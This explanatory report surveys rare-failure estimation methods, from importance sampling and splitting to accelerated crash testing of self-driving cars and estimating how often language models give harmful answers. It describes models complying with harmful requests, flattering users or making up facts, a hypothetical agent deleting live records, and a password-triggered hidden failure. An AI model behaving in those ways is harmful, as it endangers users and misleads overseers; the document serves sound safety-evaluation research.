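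In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a version of cross-entropy-based importance sampling missed one of three failure regions. Sampling from proposals with heavier tails, which generate extreme cases more often, was more likely to find that region, but it can still miss others.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting keeps the system's real probabilities and divides the path to failure into steps, each more likely than the failure itself. A tester runs many simulations, saves the ones that get partway to a failure, and restarts copies from those points with new random events. The probability of failure is the product of the steps' probabilities.

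Suppose the failure is a warehouse robot striking a worker:

- In 10,000 simulated shifts, the robot comes within a metre of a worker in 120. The tester saves the state of each of these simulations at that moment.
- The tester starts 10,000 new runs from the 120 saved states. In 95 of them, the robot comes within ten centimetres.
- From those 95 states, the tester starts another 10,000 runs, and the robot strikes the worker in 88.

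The estimate is 0.012 × 0.0095 × 0.0088, or about one in a million shifts. If the runs were independent, the relative standard error would be about √(1/120 + 1/95 + 1/88), or 17%. Plain sampling would need about 33 million shifts to reach the same error, compared with 30,000 runs here. The real error is somewhat larger because runs restarted from the same state share a history.

Splitting can also miss failures that happen in an unusual way. Suppose the robot comes within a metre of a worker kneeling behind a pallet in one shift in 100,000, and one in ten of these encounters ends in a collision. This adds another one in a million to the collision rate. But the first 10,000 shifts have only about a 10% chance of including such an encounter, so about nine times out of ten the final estimate is again around half the true rate. Running many more shifts in the first stage would help, but adding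 runs to the later stages would not. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) similarly warns that too few samples at each stage can make the final estimate substantially inaccurate.

Researchers are still working on problems with several kinds of failure. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds failure regions and fits a proposal distribution to them in separate steps. In its experiments, rival methods, including versions of cross-entropy and splitting, often became unstable or failed on problems with many variables and several failure regions. The new method also ensures finite variance, but the paper cautions that this alone doesn't make an estimate stable with a limited number of draws.

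All these methods work by making the system fail often. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. An agent connected to real systems could do damage while it is being tested, whereas a simulated collision hurts nobody.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Cross-entropy and splitting need a score that shows when the system is getting closer to failure, but some tests record only whether it failed. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early DeepMind experiment on agents trained by trial and error, used data from the agent's own training to get around this.

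The tests used two simulators. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body, starting from a random standing pose, and failed if it fell over. A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester choosing poses at random would need over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent had used in training.

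Earlier versions of the same agents failed much more often, and Uesato and colleagues used records of those failures to train a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. The predictor doesn't need to get the overall failure rate right, because overestimating the risk of every starting condition tenfold wouldn't change the order of the conditions or the proposal built from the predictions.

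To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks for the driving agent or 10,000 poses for the humanoid, ran the agent only on the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. The search took 5 episodes for the median driving agent, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and 33 for the median humanoid agent, compared with 110,000. Across the five agents of each type, the median reduction in episodes was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. With predictor training time included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

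They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This was often much faster than random testing, but it revealed no failures in one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those conditions and could still fail on others.

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. The same starting condition could lead to success or failure, because the tester didn't control all of the randomness. They proved that the best proposal in this case multiplies the real probability of each starting condition by the square root of its chance of failure. A condition that causes failure 1% of the time should therefore appear a tenth as often, relative to its real frequency, as one that always does. Since nobody knows the true chances, they used the predictor's estimates.

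They then counted how many episodes each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time:

| Agent | Random testing | Guided by the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 episodes | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 | 34-fold |

These savings are much smaller than those for the search, because an accurate estimate has to account for every important kind of failure, while the search only had to find one failure of any kind.

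The method also helped to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them after 500,000 episodes in total, so it could not rank them. Using the predictor, the team quickly found the weak versions and selected one that was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would not have worked well.

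Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the final agent failing in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions. If training removes the old failures but leaves or introduces an unrelated one, the predictor has no data from which to learn it. When the predictor rates a dangerous condition as safe, the estimate varies widely between runs, and a limited test will often underestimate the failure rate.

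They argue that their results show good coverage of the possible failures. They had unusually strong evidence to check this against, because they measured the true failure rates by running 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes at random. A developer who can't run millions of random episodes has no such benchmark. Still, an estimate that missed half of the failures would count as correct under their factor-of-three standard, though the predictor also outperformed random testing under stricter standards.

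A suggested safeguard is to run random testing alongside the guided method and use its result if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It protects against a poor predictor only when failures are common enough for random testing to find.

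## Rare crashes in driving simulators

Importance sampling requires two inputs, a set of situations and the real probability of each. For a self-driving car, a traffic model can supply both. Researchers at the University of Michigan have built such models and used them to estimate crash rates with thousands of times fewer test drives than plain simulation needs. But these estimates leave out any crash that the traffic model can't produce.

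### Where scenarios come from

A scenario is a short traffic situation, such as another car cutting in ahead. Testers take scenarios from recorded traffic, crash reports and experts' lists of hazards, and each source leaves out different rare events.

Recordings of real driving contain very few crashes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that a traffic model built from such recordings can therefore simulate realistic driving but still produce crashes at the wrong rate. Researchers often use only part of the recordings. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) kept only dry, daylight driving at about 45 to 90 miles per hour for the highway traffic model in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*.

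Crash reconstructions are based on real crashes, but only those that left enough evidence. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) says near misses are hard to reconstruct because the necessary information usually doesn't exist. Most crash reports also involve human drivers, whose mistakes may differ from those of software.

Experts can list hazards that nobody has recorded, but only those they think of. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu and colleagues chose 14 driving skills for a city test, such as responding to a pedestrian or joining a roundabout. The skills cover the crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021, leaving out the types that made up the rest.

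Liu and colleagues also warn against testing only unusual hazards. They cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That percentage isn't weighted by severity, so the remaining crashes could still cause much of the harm.

### From a scenario to test cases

To make a scenario testable, the tester describes it with numbers. For the cut-in, Liu and colleagues used the distance between the two cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move across. The other car then keeps a constant speed and doesn't react. They took the natural distribution of the two numbers from 11,701 recorded cut-ins.

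They then calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard human drivers had braked. A high-risk case requires braking as hard as the hardest 1% of the recorded responses. They left out trivial cases and those in which a collision was unavoidable. Leaving out unavoidable collisions is reasonable in a test of reactions, but such crashes happen on real roads, and a more cautious car might have avoided the situation.

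The test had 36 cut-in cases, and the car drove each one three times. If the car never collides, the test concludes with 95% confidence that it has the skill. That confidence level assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, with a narrower definition of "similar" for harder cases. In the worked example in Part I, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case to zero. The 95% figure therefore reflects how thoroughly the cases cover the range of possibilities, and the test could miss a failure that occurs only at a few exact positions.

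Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and it passed 6 of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of cases when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but in none when the pedestrian crossed at one. These are conditional failure rates on deliberately difficult cases. *TeraSim*, a 2025 paper on the Michigan simulator, cautions that predefined scenarios can't give a reliable crash rate because their mix doesn't match real traffic.

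On a physical test track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases the team tried. The tests used robotic platforms to carry a dummy car and a dummy child. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, ten passes would only put the failure rate below about 26%.

### Natural traffic with a few hostile moves

To estimate a crash rate, the tester needs continuous traffic in which manoeuvres occur about as often as they do on real roads. Feng and colleagues built a "naturalistic driving environment" from about 186 million data points that instrumented cars collected in Michigan. Every second, the simulator selects one of 33 manoeuvres for each car: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. The probability of each manoeuvre matches how often real drivers made it in the same situation.

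This traffic is as uneventful as the real thing. In 2,000 kilometres of simulation it produced no crashes and not even a close cut-in. Feng and colleagues therefore added a program that makes a few of the surrounding cars hostile at selected moments. The program scores each manoeuvre open to each nearby car:

criticality = how often real drivers make the manoeuvre × the chance that it leads to a crash

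The second factor depends on the tested car, whose workings the tester may not know. The program estimates it with a surrogate model, a simple simulated driver that stands in for the tested car. The nearby car with the highest total criticality becomes the attacker and draws its next manoeuvre from a mixture:

q = ε × natural distribution + (1 − ε) × criticality, scaled to add up to 1

All the other cars keep driving naturally. If no manoeuvre has any criticality, so does everyone.

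Suppose a driver in the next lane would cut in dangerously one time in 10,000, and this is the only critical manoeuvre. With ε at 0.5, the attacker cuts in about half the time. The program multiplies the weight of the test drive by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, each time the attacker cuts in, and by about 2 each time it doesn't. A crash that follows two cut-ins counts as 0.00000004 of a crash.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated driving programs in 400-metre drives, using a separate test program that altered some of the nearby cars' manoeuvres to make crashes more frequent. The safer driving program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), crashed in 4.6% of these drives. After weighting to correct for the altered traffic, its rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles, compared with one per 479,000 miles for human drivers on US highways. For all five types of collision,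 the weighted rates matched those from natural simulated traffic within the chosen precision. The test program had altered only about 1.5% of the nearby cars' manoeuvres.

The other driving program used the same standard traffic formulas as the surrogate model, so it was an easy case for the method. The program trained by reinforcement learning is better evidence that the method can work on an unfamiliar driver.

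### Learning only from dangerous moments

The attacking cars in the 2021 work followed hand-built rules, which limited how complex a situation they could handle. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a car should attack (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because nearly all the training data showed uneventful driving, and the few useful moments got lost in it.

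Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uneventful steps of a drive and joins the rest, so the network uses the drive's outcome to learn only about decisions made at dangerous moments. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of all steps, including every step of 80.5% of the drives. A network trained on the remaining steps became good at causing crashes, while the same network made no progress when trained on all the steps.

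Feng and colleagues trained the network to reduce the variance of the crash-rate estimate, because causing many crashes doesn't necessarily produce a good estimate. The network receives no reward or penalty for a drive without a crash. It receives a penalty for a crash, which is larger when the crash has a larger importance weight. This penalizes leaving common kinds of crash rare in the test.

The estimated crash rate also depended on how the training data was collected. When the network learned from drives it controlled itself, the test underestimated the crash rate. The estimate agreed with the rate in natural traffic once a separate, unchanging attacker generated the training drives.

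The team then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source Autoware system. It drove on a 4-kilometre highway track at the American Center for Mobility and on the streets of Mcity, the university's artificial town. The other vehicles were virtual. A simulator tracked the real car's position and sent it the virtual cars' movements, so collisions with them caused no damage.

The table shows how many test drives each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

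| Test | In natural traffic | With attackers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, highway simulation, traffic formulas | 44 million | 87,000 | 500 |
| 2021, highway simulation, reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,000 | 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane highway simulation | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| 2023, real car on the highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
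| 2023, real car at Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reported a 99.99% reduction in test miles. The 2023 study it announced gives a speedup of 1,000 to 100,000 times, but only the track tests support the upper end.

The track figures also have weaker support. Plain sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach this precision, since (1.645/0.3)² is about 30, so the number of natural drives needed is roughly 30 divided by the crash rate. In the highway simulation, the team could check that rate against 234 million natural drives. Driving a real car around Mcity 21 million times was not feasible, so the track comparison relies on an estimated crash rate. If the accelerated test missed half of the crashes, it would halve the estimated rate and double the calculated speed-up.

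### Unbiased relative to the traffic model

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that the estimates have the same expected value as tests in the naturalistic driving environment. The correction removes the distortion that the attackers introduce, but not errors in the traffic model.

A manoeuvre that no recorded driver made has a probability of zero in the 2021 model, so its criticality is also zero and no attacker will perform it. The hardest braking available to attackers is 4 metres per second squared. A real driver making an emergency stop on a dry road can brake about twice as hard, and the car behind has to cope with that.

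In their 2023 study, Feng and colleagues discuss a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers. They modelled two, road layout and moving objects, and left out the other four: road signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, weather, and digital information. The test therefore gives a precise estimate of risk that excludes crashes that depend on those four layers.

Crash-rate estimates can change greatly between studies. In the Michigan group's 2026 study, Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, and Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The 21 million natural drives calculated for Mcity in 2023 imply about 1.4 crashes per million drives. Even if each of those drives covered 400 metres, the later estimate is about 500 times higher. Both the driving software and the traffic model had changed,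 so the comparison can't show which caused the difference. Each estimate may still be unbiased for its own traffic model.

A system that crashes every 330 miles is also easy to test, because plain simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on a car that rarely crashes.

The laps did reveal failures that no one had written into a scenario. In one, a car edged into a small roundabout and Autoware.Universe planned a new path around it, then stopped and stayed there. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, which a grid of test cases can miss. The developers fixed the problem after the team reported it. In another failure, the system stopped in the middle of an intersection to yield to a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic signals.

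### When the tested car differs from its stand-in

The attackers concentrate on situations that are dangerous for the surrogate model. If the tested car has a weakness that the surrogate lacks, the program detects no danger there and lets traffic behave naturally, so the weakness appears only as often as it would on a real road.

Yang, Bai and colleagues warn in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) that this can make the test underestimate the crash rate. Feng and colleagues had proved that their estimate is unbiased for any surrogate, as long as ε is above zero, and expected that a poor surrogate would only make the test less efficient. Both claims can be true, because an unbiased estimate can still be too low in most individual tests.

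In the 2021 figures, the accelerated test of the safer driving program covered about 5,800 miles. If a second weakness had also caused one crash per 1.54 million miles, but the surrogate had handled it safely, the test would have had about a 0.4% chance of encountering it. If the test missed it, the estimated crash rate would have been half the true rate.

Yang and colleagues use several surrogates with different weaknesses. They start the test with a blend of these surrogates and compare the crash risk each one predicts with what the tested car does. They then shift the blend towards the surrogates that predict best. They direct the search towards situations where the predictions are most wrong, and treat the error as infinite if the tested car can crash where the blend predicts no risk. In simulated overtaking, their method needed fewer tests than natural traffic or the original method.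 It still works best when at least one surrogate shares the tested car's weakness.

The 2026 Michigan test uses a model of human driving as its surrogate for the car. This is a sensible default when nothing is known about the car, but mistakes that only software makes are then the hardest for the attackers to target.

### Attackers without a correction

Other researchers train attackers simply to cause collisions. In *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024), the attacking car starts from one of eight positions around the tested car on a simulated two-lane highway. It earns a reward for hitting the tested car and smaller rewards for getting closer. Its collision rate was above 90% against both a rule-based driving program and a learned one.

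This figure isn't a crash rate for real traffic, because the method doesn't measure how likely a human driver would be to make the attacker's moves. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable.

Kulkarni and colleagues point out that working without recorded data also has an advantage, because their attackers can invent new manoeuvres while the Michigan attackers are limited to those someone has observed. But a tester couldn't recover the missing rate by adding importance weights afterwards, since a traffic model built from recordings would give an invented manoeuvre a probability of zero, and its crash would therefore get a weight of zero.

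The CRASH attackers are more useful for finding and fixing weaknesses. Kulkarni and colleagues alternated between retraining the tested car against the attackers and retraining the attackers against the improved car, which reduced the car's collision rate by 26%. They caution that a car trained only against the latest attacker can adapt too narrowly to it, so they also tried drawing opponents from a pool of earlier attackers.

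### Comparing simulated crashes with real ones

If simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones, that is some evidence that the traffic model is realistic. Yan and colleagues describe a simulated roundabout where cars keep further apart than real ones, which makes a self-driving car look safer than it is. Models trained on recordings often have the opposite fault. Their simulated drivers crash far too much because the recordings contain too little dangerous driving for the models to learn to imitate it properly.

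To control this, their own model, NeuralNDE, lets an impending conflict between simulated drivers go ahead only with a certain probability. Otherwise, a separate neural network steers the cars back to safe behaviour. Yan and colleagues adjusted the probability until the simulated crashes matched the records of a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the model reproduced the rate, types and severity of real crashes there.

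The 2026 Michigan simulator comes even closer on the overall rate, with 2.93 crashes per million miles against 3.00 in state records. But this match is also partly due to tuning. Liu and colleagues make simulated drivers crash by occasionally having them briefly ignore one of their six nearest neighbours. They then adjust the probability of each kind of error and rerun the simulation until the frequencies of the crash types fit the statistics.

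A match obtained this way shows only that the tuning worked. The model may still fail to predict crashes on a road it wasn't fitted to, or around a car that drives unlike a human. It also leaves out crashes caused by a tyre blowout or a fallen load, because every error it simulates involves overlooking another road user. Its crash total could still be correct if it produced too many crashes of other kinds.

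*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) offers stronger evidence because its model reproduced real crash rates without that correction. The model uses a heavy-tailed curve to describe how far drivers stray from their expected behaviour, so large deviations are uncommon but not extremely rare. A model with the usual bell curve consistently underestimated the crash risk. The choice of curve matters so much because ordinary driving data contain little information about the extreme behaviour that leads to crashes.

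Some researchers match the real mix of crash types but not the crash rate. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which closely reproduces the shares of detailed crash types in real data. CrashSim takes those shares as an input, so the match is not fully independent evidence of accuracy. A realistic mix helps developers decide which crash types to address first, but they can't use it to calculate how many miles pass between crashes.

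All these comparisons concern how other drivers behave, but a self-driving car also has to detect them. In the 2026 simulations, Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the system the true position of every object, so their test can't produce crashes caused by the car failing to detect a cyclist or misclassifying a lorry as sky. They name unrealistic sensor inputs and unrealistic human behaviour as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

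### Scenes that no fleet has recorded

Generative world models, which learn from video how scenes look and change, could fill some of these gaps by producing new scenes that respond to a car's actions. In February, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) introduced one that it had adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Waymo's version produces both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that its cars use.

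The Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, which learned from a very large set of videos, so it can simulate situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant on the road and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different action. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected.

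When an engineer requests a simulated scene with an elephant, the developer can measure how a car behaves around one, which it could not do from recordings of its own driving. But a requested scene has no natural probability, so the developer has to estimate how often elephants appear before the result can contribute to a crash rate.

Fidelity is harder to check for these scenes than for ordinary traffic. The Michigan group could compare its simulated crashes with five years of state records, but there are few records of cars encountering tornadoes. In its announcement, Waymo describes the scenes as highly realistic but doesn't compare simulated and real crash rates. Engineers also have to think of a scene before they can request it, as with any expert list, although a model that generates traffic freely might produce scenes they hadn't thought of.

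### A standard for simulators

Regulators increasingly have to judge safety claims based on simulation. In October, the International Organization for Standardization published a specification for this purpose, ISO/PAS 34506 (ISO, 2026). *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, 5 November) describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying the virtual environments in which developers test automated vehicles.

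The scheme assesses how well an environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. It covers closed-loop tests, in which the simulated world responds to the car, and open-loop tests, in which it doesn't. Manufacturers can use the results to support an application under UN Regulation No. 185, recently adopted rules for automated driving that require them to show their test environments are credible.

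The specification doesn't cover the validation of individual component models, such as a model of a sensor or of how a vehicle moves. It also doesn't cover the evaluation of the driving system itself, so an environment can qualify even if the car tested in it performs badly.

Neither the published scope nor the announcement mentions events missing from the data behind a simulator. The assessment of how testers use an environment could cover these events if assessors ask whether the environment can produce the situations on which a safety claim depends. A separate standard, ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), covers how to choose scenarios. It addresses coverage, and its criteria also include frequency, criticality and complexity, but testers can apply these three only to scenarios already on their list.

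## Sampling rare outputs from language models

A language model calculates the probabilities of its own answers, whereas a driving simulator needs a traffic model to supply the probabilities for its importance weights. The language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the exact probability of that answer.

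### Rare prompts and rare answers

A model may fail rarely because the prompt that exposes the failure is unusual. Schwarzer and Niekum, for example, imagine a weakness that only one prompt in a hundred million triggers. A model may also occasionally sample an unusual answer to an ordinary prompt. The overall failure rate depends on both.

Most safety tests use many prompts but draw only one or a few answers to each. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can miss. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. They first had each model choose the most likely token at every step, which gives a single fixed answer. Then they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

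| Model | Requests with a harmful fixed answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so it doesn't show that these models usually comply. The number of answers sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B below about 1,000 answers per request, but to more requests above that.

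### An early test with rare prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the non-profit Alignment Research Center estimated how often random prompts would make a language model produce a particular rare token next. These tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. They generated each prompt by choosing tokens independently according to one of eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code.

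Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for random testing to find most of these tokens even once. Two used importance sampling to search for prompts that produce a given token. The other two ran the model on ordinary prompts and extrapolated from its internal activity. The better of these last two split the activity into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and recombined them to simulate about four billion prompts.

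Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. On the four-layer model, its two versions were typically off from the true probability by factors of about 5 and 7, compared with about 9 for the better extrapolation method. Guessing the same probability for every token, which in this setting is about as informative as random testing, was off by a factor of about 14. More samples improved the better extrapolation method only up to a point, because its assumption of independence was wrong.

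These errors somewhat understate what a developer would see in practice. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which a developer looking for an unknown failure wouldn't have. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, because they come from about 4.3 billion random prompts, in which a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times.

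Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find a prompt that causes the failure. Their example is a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A failure that only a secret password triggers would be similarly hard to find by searching.

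### Drawing answers from a less guarded model

The 2026 studies mostly hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model gives a rare answer. Angell and colleagues sample from a less guarded version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and use importance weights to correct for the change. They choose among several versions with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

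Estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers drawn directly. Overall, the weighted method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. A further test used sets of 20 leading questions to measure how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts. The weighted method had its largest advantage on flattery, the rarer of the two behaviors.

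The 10,000 direct answers per request can check these estimates only down to a rate of about one in 10,000, and only loosely at that level. If one of the 10,000 is harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0003% to 0.06%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful direct answers, which makes the rarest remaining rates look too high. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it does, its direct estimate is at least ten times too high.

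Some of their estimates are far below this limit, including a rate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. That figure could be correct, or the less guarded version could have missed the ways Phi-4 is most likely to fail.

As a safeguard, they mix the less guarded version with the original at each token, though this limits the weights less than mixing whole answers does. In an equal mix, the ratio for each token can be as high as 2, so the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach 2¹⁰⁰. Having the original model finish each answer helps, because the tokens it writes alone have a ratio of 1.

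### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Measuring a one-in-a-billion rate to within 10% by counting failures would take about 100 billion answers. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing events whose probability they could calculate without waiting for them to happen.

In most of the tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step, the model calculates the chance that this token comes next. Adding up these chances until the token appears or the passage ends gives an estimate of the event's probability that is correct on average. For example, if the chance is 2 in 100 billion at each of 50 steps, the estimate is 1 in a billion. Averaging these estimates over many passages gave reference values with standard errors of about 1%, even for the rarest events.

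Researchers tested 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. Some events required three words to appear together, and others required a simple classifier to rate the text as profane. For each event, they trained a separate copy of the model that produced the event more often while staying close to the original.

The table shows how many passages from GPT-2 Small it took to estimate the true probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. The first row averages ten events.

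| Event | Probability | Direct sampling | Altered copy | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in a 50-token passage | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 950-fold |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was" and "and", in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | None; about 60 times slower |

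Training the copy takes far more computation than drawing a few thousand passages, so the method saves computation only for rare events. It also works less well when the event can happen in more ways. Allowing the three words to appear in any order made the event more common, but the altered copy needed over three times as many passages.

The events in these tests are unusually easy to target, because the training can directly raise the probability of the chosen words. For a real failure, such as an agent deleting important data, a developer would need a substitute signal. Yang and colleagues suggest basing it on a step the failure always requires, such as issuing a delete command. The altered copy would then also produce harmless deletions, which waste samples but don't distort the estimate. A signal that misses some ways of deleting the data is worse, because the copy may then rarely produce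 them. Yang and colleagues caution that developers can't use the importance weights seen during training to verify that the copy covers failures it hasn't produced.

### Following the failure rate back along a path

Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further) to make a failure rarer, and then need to know whether the training worked. In one example from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to write programs that compare secret codes safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the time that comparison takes to run can leak information about the secret.

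Typically, neither the 2,000 answers sampled from the model before fine-tuning nor the 2,000 sampled after contained any failures. By the rule of three, both failure rates are then below about 0.15%, but this doesn't show which is lower. It took a few hundred thousand answers to count enough failures to show that fine-tuning had helped.

Their method uses a series of altered models in which the failure becomes steadily more common. Over part of this path, the logarithm of the failure rate follows a roughly straight line. A tester can measure the rate where failures are common and follow the line back to the model of interest:

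estimated rate = measured rate × e^(−slope × distance)

Suppose 12% of answers fail five steps away from the starting point, and the failure rate falls fivefold with each step back. The estimated failure rate at the starting point is then 0.12/5⁵, or about 4 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope of the log failure rate would change this estimate by a factor of about 2.2. The estimate will also be wrong if the log failure rate doesn't change linearly with the number of steps.

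An earlier method, logit-path extrapolation, fits the line to failure rates measured at several points. Its developers tested it in May 2026 on harmful requests that the model Qwen 3 4B had not complied with in 100 attempts. They tried to identify those the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, and needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling. This is evidence that the method can rank requests by risk, but the estimated rates could still be inaccurate.

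ALE needs failures from only one point. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope of their log-probabilities, weighted by how often each answer occurs. Failures sampled at that point already occur in those proportions, so a simple average of their slopes is enough, and each slope can be computed from the model's token probabilities. The tester first finds a suitable point with a scan that needs no labels, then labels about 1,000 answers there.

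Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimated failure rates with direct counts of at least five failures each. The true rates were as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. On short pieces of code, where the failure takes a single form, a version of importance sampling similar to that of Angell and colleagues had a slightly smaller typical error but needed about four times as many labelled answers.

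### Failures that the altered model doesn't share

An altered model may fail more often than the target model but in different ways. The ALE experiments test this directly, because some tasks require a whole function, which can be insecure in several ways. For each task, Reichherzer and colleagues measured the share of the target model's failures whose program also appeared among the altered model's failures.

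The table shows six of the 12 results for these tasks. Each value is the estimate divided by the directly counted rate, so 1 is a perfect match and 0.1 means the estimate is ten times too low. The last two columns use importance sampling, one on the same answers as the extrapolation and the other at a point chosen with labelled trials.

| Counted rate, per 100,000 | Failures shared | Extrapolation | Importance sampling, same answers | Importance sampling, chosen point |
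|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 110 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

In the first row, both versions of importance sampling gave rates that were too low by a factor of more than 60. The reported 95% interval for the first version was only 0.008 to 0.02 times the counted rate, so a tester relying on it would have been falsely confident. In the second row, the same method gave a rate 11 times too high because one rare failure happened to appear and had a very large weight. Importance sampling was the more accurate method when the models shared nearly all their failures.

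Extrapolation did much better in the first two rows, but it provides no direct information about failures that the altered model never produces. Suppose the coding agent deletes live records in one of every million tasks because of ambiguous instructions, and in four of every million because of the backup mistake. Each step along the path makes the instruction failures ten times more common and leaves the backup failures unchanged. After five steps, 10% of tasks fail, almost all because of ambiguous instructions. Extrapolating back to the original model gives a failure rate of one in a million, a fifth of the true rate, and importance sampling will usually give about the same answer.

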